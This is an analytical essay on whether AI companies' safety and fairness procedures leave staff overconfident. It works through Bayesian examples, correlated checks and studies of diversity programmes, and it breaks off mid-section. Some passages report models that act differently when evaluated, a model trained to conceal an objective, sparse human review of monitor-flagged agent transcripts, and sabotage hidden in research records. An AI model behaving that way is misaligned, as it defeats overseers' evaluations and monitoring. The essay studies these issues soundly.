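# Do safety and fairness procedures make AI developers' staff too confident in outcomes they do not check?

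## The claim and the procedures it concerns

Before and after releasing a model, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test it for bias, write documentation, hold release reviews, run safety evaluations and sometimes let outsiders audit the results. Each of these is a *procedure*, meaning a formal, repeatable step that a company takes to make an AI system fair or safe. The industry calls much of this work responsible AI, or RAI. An *outcome* is what the system or the organisation actually does. Scholars of organisations, auditing and industrial accidents have described workplaces where people treat a completed procedure as a sign of a good outcome, and become more confident in that outcome than their evidence justifies. Whether the same happens to the staff of AI companies depends partly on the procedures and partly on how people interpret them.

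Suppose an engineer at a company that trains its own large language model is building a tool that reads job applications, proposes a shortlist to recruiters and writes to the applicants. The company's tracking system labels the model "passed review", but she took no part in that review. Before she connects the model to her tool, she has to decide how confident to be that the shortlist will treat applicants fairly and that the model will do no harm once it can access files and an email account.

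### What "passed review" can stand for

In a fairness test, developers compare a system's results across demographic groups. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of AI practitioners. In studies from before about 2023, such testing mostly depended on individual advocates or followed a public scandal. Later studies more often describe established in-house testing and regular use of open-source toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn.

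Whether a tool passes a fairness check can depend on the measure used. Disparate impact compares the share of each group that a system selects, while equal opportunity compares the share it selects among each group's qualified members. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are qualified, and the engineer's tool shortlists 30 of each. The selection rates are equal, so the tool passes on disparate impact. But if 27 of the 30 men and only 15 of the 30 women are qualified, a qualified man had a 54% chance of being shortlisted and a qualified woman had a 30% chance, the same as if the tool had picked women at random. A company that compared only selection rates would still record a pass. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who want to use the toolkits often do not understand the difference between these two measures.

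Any such test also depends on the developers' choice of what to predict. One healthcare model used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model's developers had explicitly worried about bias.

Documentation includes model cards and system cards, which describe how a company built and tested a model, and datasheets, which do the same for its data. Designated specialists now often write these documents. The writer of a card gathers what other people have reported and does not examine the model again. The engineer may learn from the card that somebody ran a fairness test, but the test may have had nothing to do with hiring, or may have covered an earlier version. Kroll and colleagues consider such records necessary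 for tracing failures but deny that they are "a talisman that indicates safety processes are functioning properly".

In a release review, a committee or a responsible manager decides whether a product may go out. The work behind that decision can be spread across many people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes a study of four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. A programme manager owned the protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and reported to leadership on how it was going. A compliance lead handled safety tests before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports, while a colleague graded the severity of reported failures against internal policy. Under such an arrangement, someone could approve a release from the paperwork alone, without having watched the model fail. The reviewers may also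 lack the power to stop a launch, which Kroll and colleagues list among the hazards of AI development, and a "passed" review then shows little more than that the review took place.

Capability evaluations test whether a model *can* do something dangerous, such as assist a cyberattack. Propensity evaluations test what it tends to do, for instance whether it deceives its users. Company teams run these tests, sometimes with outside evaluators or government institutes, and may set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The testers usually examine a model under test conditions. The engineer's tool combines a model with applicants' files, an email account and hurried recruiters, and Kroll and colleagues stress that harm can come from the interaction of parts that each work as specified. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*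 (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and AI agents now produce much of the test material and summarise the findings for staff.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities of its most advanced models trigger which safeguards. It governs how the company acts on evaluations of catastrophic risks, so a company can comply with it fully while its model ranks job applicants unfairly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most frameworks had almost nothing on finding risks that nobody had yet thought of, seven of the twelve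 scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only what is written in the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies may do more or less than they document.

Outside audits are meant to give an independent view, but auditors' access is limited. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any ordinary user. These evaluators focused more on models than on the organisations behind them, and depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They assessed systems at a single point in time, while the companies kept updating them, so an audit from the spring may not describe the version an engineer connects in the autumn. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and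 place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still get much of their information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider feasible.

### The argument

A team can complete any of these procedures without learning the outcome. Some assessors rate process and outcomes separately, as in the rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), but even that scheme's top outcome rating for system updates describes a team that runs and reviews its tests before roll-out. That rating measures whether the organisation follows its guidance. Finding out whether qualified women reach the shortlist requires an *outcome check*, a direct look at the outcome that does not depend on the procedure meant to secure it. For example, the engineer's company could ask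 experienced recruiters to read a sample of accepted and rejected applications without telling them what the tool had recommended.

The claim that procedures make staff too confident can then be put as an argument:

1. Most staff cannot check most outcomes themselves, and rely on procedures instead.
2. The existence or completion of a procedure raises their confidence that the outcome is good.
3. The procedure is weaker evidence of a good outcome than that confidence requires.
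4. Staff do not correct for the difference.

Therefore their confidence is unwarranted: it is higher than the available evidence supports, even if the outcome happens to be good.

Trusting colleagues' work can still be reasonable. An engineer who was 70% sure that the model was fair, and is 80% sure after seeing the label, may have judged well. If she becomes 99% sure, whether that confidence is justified depends heavily on what the reviewers did. The argument therefore depends on how much her confidence rises compared with the label's probative value, meaning how strongly it should change her belief. Her inability to check the outcome matters because looking at it directly would give her a chance to find any error and revise her view.

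Three other complaints about AI companies resemble this one but need different evidence. One is that companies deceive the public. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) addresses this complaint by comparing what chatbot developers do with what they say about responsible AI, both on their websites and by joining government codes of conduct. The two could differ even if everyone inside the company knew the truth, in which case the staff would not be overconfident. A company could also say only what it believes while its staff share the same mistaken belief.

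Procedures can be useful even if they make staff overconfident. A test that catches two thirds of serious faults is worth running, but its users would be wrong to treat a pass as proof that there are none. Deng and colleagues cite practitioners who said a Google design guidebook had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. Kroll and colleagues recommend incident rehearsals and similar exercises, but think these become hazards once people believe they have "solved" safety.

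The claim is also different from a charge of carelessness. Kroll and colleagues assume, as is common in safety science, that the people who run a system generally act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. The engineer could read every page of the model card, follow each instruction in it and still be too sure of the outcome. Telling her to take more care would not help much if she lacks information about that outcome.

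### What would support or defeat each premise

The four premises can fail independently. The engineer may be able to see how real applicants fared, so she has no need to rely on the label. She may think the label is worthless, so it does not raise her confidence. The review may have included a thorough check of outcomes, which would justify high confidence. Or the label may reassure her at first, but she then lowers her estimate because she knows how such reviews go. In any of these cases the conclusion would not hold for her, and evidence for one premise does little to establish the others.

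The relevant evidence on reliance is about access and workload. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies, and that automated monitors handle most of the rest. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. A small random sample can reveal a lot about a large population, but these 50 have already passed through automated filters, so reading them shows how accurate the flags are and hardly anything about what the monitors miss. Senior staff still decide on releases, and they too must rely largely on what others report.

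These figures come from the companies' voluntary disclosures and cover the conduct of agents, not the fairness of products. For fairness, the obstacle to checking is more often the division of labour. Deng and colleagues describe developers of general-purpose models who cannot see data from real users, and application developers who know little about the design decisions in the models they build on. Independent checking also takes a lot of work. One round of outside review of a single Google DeepMind safety case took a team of six about four person-months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), and no engineer can do that for every component she uses. The premise about reliance therefore looks sound for most staff at large developers.

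Experiments are the best way to test whether completing a procedure raises confidence, because the question is causal. Researchers can show comparable people the same system, with or without a label saying the procedure was completed, and ask how confident they are in it. Few studies of AI practitioners use experiments. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues add that frontier companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, remain understudied.

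Measuring how reliable a pass is requires comparing the procedure's results with outcomes known from another source. One way is to plant faults and count how many the procedure misses. The American Transportation Security Administration tests its airport screeners this way by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of test for AI companies. Outside testers have already planted failures to see what automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review the monitors' alarms.

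The hardest premise to establish is that staff fail to correct for weak procedures, because it requires knowing what they believe as well as what they do. An engineer who ships the tool may be convinced that it is fair, or may have private doubts but ship it to meet a deadline. The best evidence would be probability estimates that staff wrote down before anyone knew the outcome, which researchers later compared with what happened. Interviews are weaker evidence, but they give some reason to doubt the premise. Many of the practitioners Deng and colleagues cite fear that their company's responsible AI work is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise, and people with that fear may well give less weight to a passed check.

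## How much confidence a completed procedure justifies

The engineer can work out how much the label "passed review" should raise her confidence if she knows how common serious faults are, how often the review catches one, and how often it passes a system that has none. She can combine these using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The more often sound systems pass compared with faulty ones, the more a pass should raise her confidence. If both pass equally often, a pass should not change her confidence at all.

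### A single review

At a hypothetical company, 20% of the systems that reach review have a serious fault. The review catches 60% of the faulty systems and passes 95% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. The reviewers stop 120 of the faulty systems and pass the other 80, along with 760 of the sound ones. So 840 systems pass, and the chance that any one of them has a serious fault is 80 in 840, or 9.5%.

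Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(fault | pass) = P(pass | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(pass) = (0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.095

The engineer should have been 80% confident that a system was sound before the review, and she should be 90.5% confident after it passes. The second figure is her *warranted confidence*, the degree of belief that her evidence supports.

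Now suppose she believes that the review catches 95% of serious faults. The same formula then gives a 1.3% chance of a fault after a pass, so she would expect about 11 faulty systems among the 840 that passed, instead of 80. Her reasoning is correct, but she overestimates the share of serious faults that the review catches.

Before the review, the odds that a system is sound are 4 to 1. A sound system is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (0.95 ÷ 0.40), so a pass multiplies the odds by that amount, to 9.5 to 1. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass indicates that a system is sound. It is 19 for the review that the engineer imagines. If the review is a ceremony in which the committee approves everything, all 1,000 systems get the label, the ratio is 1, and the chance of a fault stays at 20%.

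The multiplier depends mostly on the share of faults that a review misses. A review that misses 40% of faults cannot multiply the odds by more than 2.5, even if it never raises a false alarm. The multiplier also varies by type of fault. A careful security review that never looks at hiring decisions has a multiplier of 1 for fairness.

In this example, a rejection is stronger evidence of a fault than a pass is of soundness. The reviewers stop 160 systems, of which 120, or 75%, are faulty, compared with 20% of all the systems they review. The company greatly benefits from keeping those 120 faulty systems out of use. But a colleague who checks the rejections and finds most of them justified learns little about the 80 faulty systems that passed.

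The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common serious faults are before review. If only 2% of systems had one, a system that passed the same review would still have a 0.9% chance of a serious fault. If half of them did, the chance would be 30%. A pass therefore justifies less confidence in a new kind of product than in a small update to one that has worked for years, even if the reviewers are equally good at reviewing both.

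### A second review

The company adds a second review with the same success rates as the first. If the two reviews make their errors independently, both miss a given fault 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The two reviews then approve 32 of the 200 faulty systems and 722 sound ones, so the chance that an approved system is faulty falls from 9.5% to 4.2%. If the second review misses the same faults and raises the same false alarms as the first, the chance stays at 9.5%, even though each approved system has passed two reviews.

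Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for one AI system auditing another, and it applies to any two checks. If each check misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always coincide), both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.5, both checks miss 28% of faults. If their false alarms are correlated to the same degree, the chance that a fault is present when both checks pass is about 7%.

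| Procedure | Systems that pass, of 1,000 | Faulty systems among them | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony that passes everything | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| One review | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Two reviews, identical errors | 840 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Two reviews, correlation of 0.5 | 797 | 56 | 7.0% |
| Two reviews, independent errors | 754 | 32 | 4.2% |
| One review that catches 95% of faults | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |

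Keeping the checkers apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In a million simulated cases, the versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

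Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and several programmers handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. They acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs, and that a system of several versions could still be more reliable than a single one, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

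The same problem arises when AI models check other AI models, and automated monitors already do most of the checking of agents inside the leading companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate judges (about 68% each) whose errors were independent would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The models' errors overlapped much more than the difficulty of the items could explain, when difficulty was measured by how much the people disagreed.

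Statisticians can convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent checks. For *n* checks with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By this formula, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ *ρ*, or about 4.8.

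The better judges' errors were no more independent than those of weaker judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for a panel of five weaker models, but this was hardly better than the three models did individually. A company should choose the stronger judges, but should not become much more confident just because all three agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

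Human reviewers can also make the same errors because they read the same material. If two committees rely on the same model card, neither can find a fault that the card leaves out. A second committee would add more if it examined the shortlist itself, even if its members were no more skilled than those of the first. The formula only shows what a given correlation would imply, so studies of double-checking are needed to find out how well a second person's check works in practice.

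### Lucky passes and calibration

A single outcome cannot show whether someone's confidence was warranted. Suppose the engineer overrates the review and is 98.7% sure that a passed system is sound, and it is. Her confidence was still too high, because 80 of the 840 systems with the same label were faulty and nothing in her evidence distinguished hers from those. A colleague who was 90.5% sure would have had the right level of confidence even if his system turned out to be one of the 80.

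She may also not learn from experience that she is too confident. Systems that pass are sound about nine times in ten, so most of what she sees fits her belief that they nearly always are. Some faults may also stay hidden, such as when a qualified applicant never hears back and never learns why.

Overconfidence can be measured when there are many predictions to compare with outcomes. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the predicted events happen. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of a sunny day are wrong one time in twenty. If that accuracy continues, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next such prediction.

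The company could measure its staff's calibration by asking them to write down how likely they think each system that passes is to be sound. It would then run an outcome check on a random sample of those systems and subtract the share that proved sound from the average stated probability. If the staff were 98.7% confident on average and 90.5% of the systems were sound, they would be overconfident by about 8 percentage points. The sample has to include systems that nobody has complained about, since complaints reveal only some faults.

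Checking a sample of 50 passed systems could be enough to show the error. Staff who believe the 1.3% figure would expect to find at most one faulty system, but at the true rate of 9.5% they would find about five. If the 1.3% figure were right, only about one in 2,000 such samples would contain five or more.

The group average can hide large individual errors because overconfident and underconfident people cancel each other out. Researchers therefore also group predictions by stated probability and check, for instance, whether the systems that staff called 90% likely to be sound were sound 90% of the time. People can be well calibrated even if they don't use the review. Someone who ignores every verdict and always says 80% is perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 systems, but her estimate is too low for the systems that passed and far too high for those the reviewers stopped, only a quarter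 of which are sound.

A group can also be underconfident. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate the reliability of their own programs. The 21 who gave a figure estimated 93% on average, while the programs succeeded in an average of 99.9% of the test cases. Most of the programmers underrated their own work, but anyone who assumed that the versions failed independently would still have been too confident in the reliability of several versions combined.

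### An unmeasured detection rate

The invented company knows that its detection rate is 60%, but real companies often have no such figure. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), "a key assumption" of model evaluation is that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one test of that assumption, researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the objective was. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the teams found it; the team that failed had no access to the training data.

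With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In the invented company, the chance of a fault after a pass would be 18% at the low end of that range and less than 1% at the high end. The real uncertainty is larger, because all four teams examined the same model with the same planted objective and had different access to it.

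Even if the engineer does not know the detection rate, she cannot justify just any level of confidence. If she thinks 60% and 95% are equally likely, she should average the two miss rates, which gives a 5.6% chance of a fault after a pass. If she has no idea and treats every detection rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, the chance is 11.6%. She could reasonably improve on that estimate if she knows who carried out the review and how long they spent on it.

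If 20% of systems have serious faults, the engineer can be 99% confident in a passed system only if the review catches more than 96% of those faults. To support that figure with planted faults alone, the company would have to plant 77 that are about as hard to find as real ones, and the reviewers would have to catch them all. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that used planted faults in research records. At one threshold, human auditors flagged 51% of the tampered records and 31% of the honest ones, so a clean verdict multiplies the odds that a record is honest by only 1.4.

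Staff can be badly calibrated even when their confidence is reasonable given their evidence. Suppose the reviewers had caught 95 of 100 planted faults, but real faults were harder to find and they caught only 60% of those. Staff who relied on the test would be badly calibrated, but their confidence would have been reasonable if they had no reason to think the planted faults unusually easy to find. It would stop being reasonable once outcome checks began to turn up more faults than they expected. Researchers who find that staff are overconfident on average therefore also have to know what the staff had been told before they can judge whether the staff believed more than their evidence supported.

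### Catastrophes without an outcome record

When a catastrophe is rare, there may be no outcomes to compare with predictions. A company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe may overestimate how much that record shows. If each release had carried a 14% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 releases. To rule out a risk above one in a thousand per release with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Even then, the calculation assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, but a more capable model may be.

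Software engineers had the same problem with aircraft controls and other systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs. Combining several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because experiments also cannot show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

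Staff can still have other grounds for confidence. They may know that a model cannot carry out a necessary step of an attack, or that a safeguard has stopped many realistic attempts. A company can check predictions about these smaller matters and find out whether the people who make them are well calibrated. But people who predict individual steps well may still judge the whole badly, and the uncertainties add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case required 99.3% confidence in each part.

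The definition of unwarranted confidence still applies when no catastrophe ever occurs. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the next release will be safe, only because the 20 earlier releases caused no catastrophe, is more confident than that evidence allows. Calling that person overconfident then depends on an argument about the evidence, which others can dispute, instead of a count of outcomes. People can also defend different starting probabilities, so in such cases the evidence may support a wide range of confidence levels.

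### Relying on other people's expertise

These standards may seem to ask too much of the engineer. Companies have reviewers so that other people can rely on them, just as patients rely on a laboratory's blood tests without measuring its accuracy themselves. If all of a company's employees repeated one another's work, the company would finish very little.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends this kind of reliance on philosophical grounds. He believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. In his view, one person can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, even if she could not understand the other person's evidence. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, most of her beliefs would be crude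 and poorly tested, so rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself".

However, the argument has conditions. Hardwig says that a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The engineer relies on the label, which records a committee's decision. The committee read a model card, whose writer summarised a colleague's test. If that colleague compared only selection rates, nobody in the chain has evidence about whether qualified women reach the shortlist, and approval of the card by ten more people would not change that.

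Hardwig's account of expertise also depends on the expert's methods working. He defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, and expects them to be wrong less often than other people when such inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. A review's detection rate is a measure of that effectiveness. If a committee has reviewed systems for years without ever finding out which faults it missed, its experience is weak evidence that its approvals are reliable.

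A person can also defer to someone without being nearly certain that they are right. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's, which is a reason for the engineer to accept the committee's verdict over her own guess. In the invented company that would be sensible, since a pass should raise her confidence from 80% to 90.5%, though not to 98.7%.

People trust doctors and mechanics without asking for a measured detection rate, but many of these experts learn when they are wrong. Hardwig's example of simple reliance is a service station attendant who tells him that his oil is fine. If attendants were often wrong about that, drivers would soon find out. Recruiters who use a hiring tool get much weaker feedback, because they rarely see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Someone has to look deliberately for mistakes that ordinary experience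 does not reveal.

The division of labour makes the engineer's reliance rational, and can justify high confidence, when someone has measured the detection rate and found it high. She doesn't have to measure it herself. One team could do it for the whole company by planting faults in the review process and checking a sample of passed systems, and the result could appear beside the label. Without such a measurement or an equivalent track record, she may still be right to use the model if she has no better option, but she has little reason to be almost certain that it is sound.

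If the reviewers tell the engineer that they catch 95% of serious faults, and she has no reason to doubt them, it is reasonable for her to believe it. But if they never measured the rate, their own confidence is unjustified, and everyone who trusts them will be too confident. The engineer could discover this by asking how they arrived at the figure.

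## Experiments on whether a fair-looking procedure changes judgements of outcomes

An engineer who sees the label "passed review" may become more confident because of it, or she may already be confident because she trusts her company. Psychologists' experiments on how people judge employers with diversity programmes can separate these possibilities. They test whether people become more confident when a procedure exists or has been completed, though the participants do not build AI systems.

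### Accepting a decision and believing it is right

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, rather than of the decision itself. Thibaut and Walker wrote an influential book on it in 1975, and Lind and Tyler reviewed the research in 1988. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) summarises this work as finding that people see a procedure as fair when it is consistent and neutral, and when those in charge treat them with respect and listen to them. The perceived fairness of a procedure often affects people's satisfaction and their trust in the authorities more than the outcome does. The *fair process effect* is the tendency to judge an outcome more favourably when the procedure seems fair.

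People who have had a chance to state their views are more satisfied with a decision, even if it goes against them and they know that their views had no influence on it. Lind and Tyler suggest that people take being heard as a sign that the group regards them as full members.

However, people can accept a decision without believing that it is right. Suppose the engineer argues against releasing the hiring tool, and the committee hears her out but approves the release. She may accept the decision because she thinks the committee reached it properly. This is *procedural legitimacy*, and companies depend on it because most disagreements end with someone being overruled. But she may still expect the tool to reject qualified women. Then her confidence in the outcome has not risen, and the premise is false for her.

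Studies of satisfaction and trust therefore support the premise only indirectly. The engineer who reads the label also took no part in the review, so she cannot be reassured by having had a say in it. In more relevant experiments, observers report what they believe about how a company treats other people.

### Diversity programmes and evidence of unfairness

Kaiser, Major and colleagues ran six experiments on diversity structures, their term for policies, training, awards and other measures that a company presents as helping women or minorities. All the participants were White, and three of the experiments included only men. The researchers expected these participants to believe that a company with such measures treated women and minorities more fairly, even when there was evidence that it did not.

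In the largest experiment, 243 American adults read about a fictitious investment company. Some saw its diversity statement, and others saw a similarly worded mission statement. One group then saw charts showing that the company had promoted 28% of its White employees and 10% of its minority employees. Another saw equal rates of 25%, and a third saw no figures. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about a Black broker who was suing the company for discrimination. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with various statements, for example that the company treats minorities with respect.

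Participants who had seen the diversity statement rated the company's fairness to minorities 4.63 on average, compared with 4.33 for the others. This difference is small. Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.21. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen the diversity statement would give the higher rating about 56% of the time.

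Ratings averaged 5.25 when the promotion figures were equal and 3.88 when they were unequal, a gap more than four times as large as the one between the two statements. Among people who saw unequal figures, the effect of the diversity statement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was clear only among those who saw no figures, whose position was most like that of an engineer who sees only a label. But the statement's effect did not differ reliably between these groups, so the experiment cannot show whether evidence of unfairness removes it.

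Another experiment resembles the case of the engineer's hiring tool. Kaiser and colleagues told 66 men that a company's managers had to attend a training programme. Some men read that it was called "Fostering Women's Success", and others that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". The men then saw a table of 20 male and 20 female applicants, in which every man had a female counterpart with identical credentials. The company had chosen seven men and three women for interview. The men who had read about the women's programme rated the company as fairer to women than the other men did (5.65 compared with 5.05, *d* = 0.72). They were also less inclined to side with women who might sue it (*d* = 0.49).

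Both groups remembered the number of women on the shortlist fairly accurately, but they recalled about 15 women among the 40 applicants when there had been 20. If there had been 15, a shortlist with three or four women in ten would have matched the pool. So some of the men may not have noticed that the shortlist was unfair, whichever programme they had read about.

The experiment on pay avoids this problem. In it, 39 male students acted as consultants and examined the records of ten men and ten women at a company. They learned that only job level, seniority, education and a motivation rating should determine pay. On average the women matched the men on all four but earned $41,800, while the men earned $51,600. Some students also read that the company had a diversity statement and encouraged its managers to take diversity training. These students rated the company as fairer than the other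 students did (*d* = 0.66) and were less sure that it discriminated against women (6.85 compared with 8.53 on a ten-point scale, *d* = 0.92). Both groups remembered that the women earned less and were at least as well qualified.

This is the best evidence in the six experiments that signs of a fair procedure can change what people believe about an outcome they have examined. The students still tended to think the company was unfair, since 6.85 is towards the "yes" end of the scale, but they were less certain of it. They were judging the whole company from 20 records, so it may have been reasonable to give the diversity measures a little weight. But a statement of values and some optional training are weak evidence of fairness compared with a 19% pay gap, and they moved the average by 1.7 points.

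The remaining three experiments concerned complaints. In one, 55 men read a shortened news report about a real lawsuit in which women accused the drug company Novartis of sex discrimination. In some of the men's reports, a company lawyer mentioned that *Working Mother* magazine had repeatedly listed Novartis among the 100 best companies. Those men found the women's case less convincing (*d* = 0.75) and Novartis fairer to women (*d* = 0.64). The fairness result was not statistically significant when the analysis included six men who had misremembered whether their report mentioned the listing. In another experiment, 150 adults read about the Black broker's lawsuit without any promotion figures. Those who had seen the diversity statement found his claim less valid and liked him less (*d* = 0.39 for both).

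Kaiser and colleagues also recruited 53 people with management experience, averaging about six years. Half listed their employers' efforts to increase diversity, and half listed their employers' environmental efforts. All then judged a Black employee's discrimination complaint as if it had come from their own company. Those who had listed diversity efforts rated the complaint's validity at 3.50 out of seven, compared with 4.86 for the others (*d* = 0.79), and took it less seriously.

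This was the only one of the six experiments in which people judged their own organisation. It changed only what the managers were thinking about, because their employers had the same programmes whichever list they wrote. Some of those employers may have treated people well, in which case doubting the complaint could have been reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that thinking about a procedure can make people more sceptical of a complaint, but not that the managers became too sceptical.

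### Who is reassured

*It's Fair for Us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments that tested whether diversity measures reassure women, a group they are meant to protect. White people and men may want to believe that a system in which they do well is fair, but if that were the only reason diversity measures reassure people, the measures should not reassure women.

In one experiment, 113 women saw the same training programmes and the same shortlist of seven men and three women. Those who had also read about the women's programme rated the company as fairer to women (*d* = 0.68) and supported a lawsuit against it less (*d* = 0.44), much as the men had. In another experiment, 141 female students read about a woman who was suing her employer. Those who had read about the women's programme thought the company fairer (*d* = 0.62) and discrimination against her less likely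 (*d* = 0.48). A diversity award had smaller effects, of about 0.3, on both judgements among 238 women who read about a lawsuit against Novartis.

The award mainly affected women who endorsed "benevolent sexism", the belief that men should cherish and protect women. It made no detectable difference to those who rejected this belief. This finding is tentative because Brady and colleagues tested three characteristics of the women in the same experiment, and the pattern was clear for perceived fairness but only marginal for perceived discrimination. They also looked at the data from the first 170 women before recruiting the rest, which can increase the chance of a false positive.

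The evidence is mixed on whether people's wider beliefs, such as how fair they think society is, make a difference. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*, Tessa Dover and Brenda Major asked 135 Latino and White students how fair they thought society was. The students then read about a company that had won either diversity awards or unrelated ones, and about a Latino employee who accused it of discrimination. Latino students who thought society was fair rated the company as fairer, and thought worse of the employee, when the company had won diversity awards. The diversity awards did not affect Latino students who thought society was unfair. Brady and colleagues measured similar beliefs among the female students they studied and found that they made no difference.

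A related claim about such beliefs has failed to replicate. Wilkins and Kaiser had reported that reminders of racial progress made people perceive more bias against White people, but only if they thought existing differences in status were legitimate. In *Replication of Wilkins & Kaiser (2014)*, Crawford, Vodapalli and colleagues (2017) ran four large preregistered replications and found none of the four effects they expected. The claim concerned racial progress, not company procedures, but the failure is a reason to be cautious about identifying who is easily reassured.

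How the reassurance works is also uncertain. Kaiser and colleagues argue that diversity measures make people think a company's procedures are fair, which then makes them see less discrimination. Participants' questionnaire answers fit that order. But when Brady and colleagues reversed the order in two of their experiments, they found partial support for that version too. Participants may have formed a better general impression of the company and answered both sets of questions accordingly.

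### Awards and biased interviews

An award can also affect how people judge a different procedure. In *Insidious Procedures*, Kirby, Kaiser and Major asked 851 students to judge a company's plan for job interviews. Some read that interviewers would ask every candidate the same questions, and others read that interviewers could choose their own. Earlier research had found that interviews disadvantage minority applicants more when interviewers choose their own questions. The company had won an award for either diversity or customer care.

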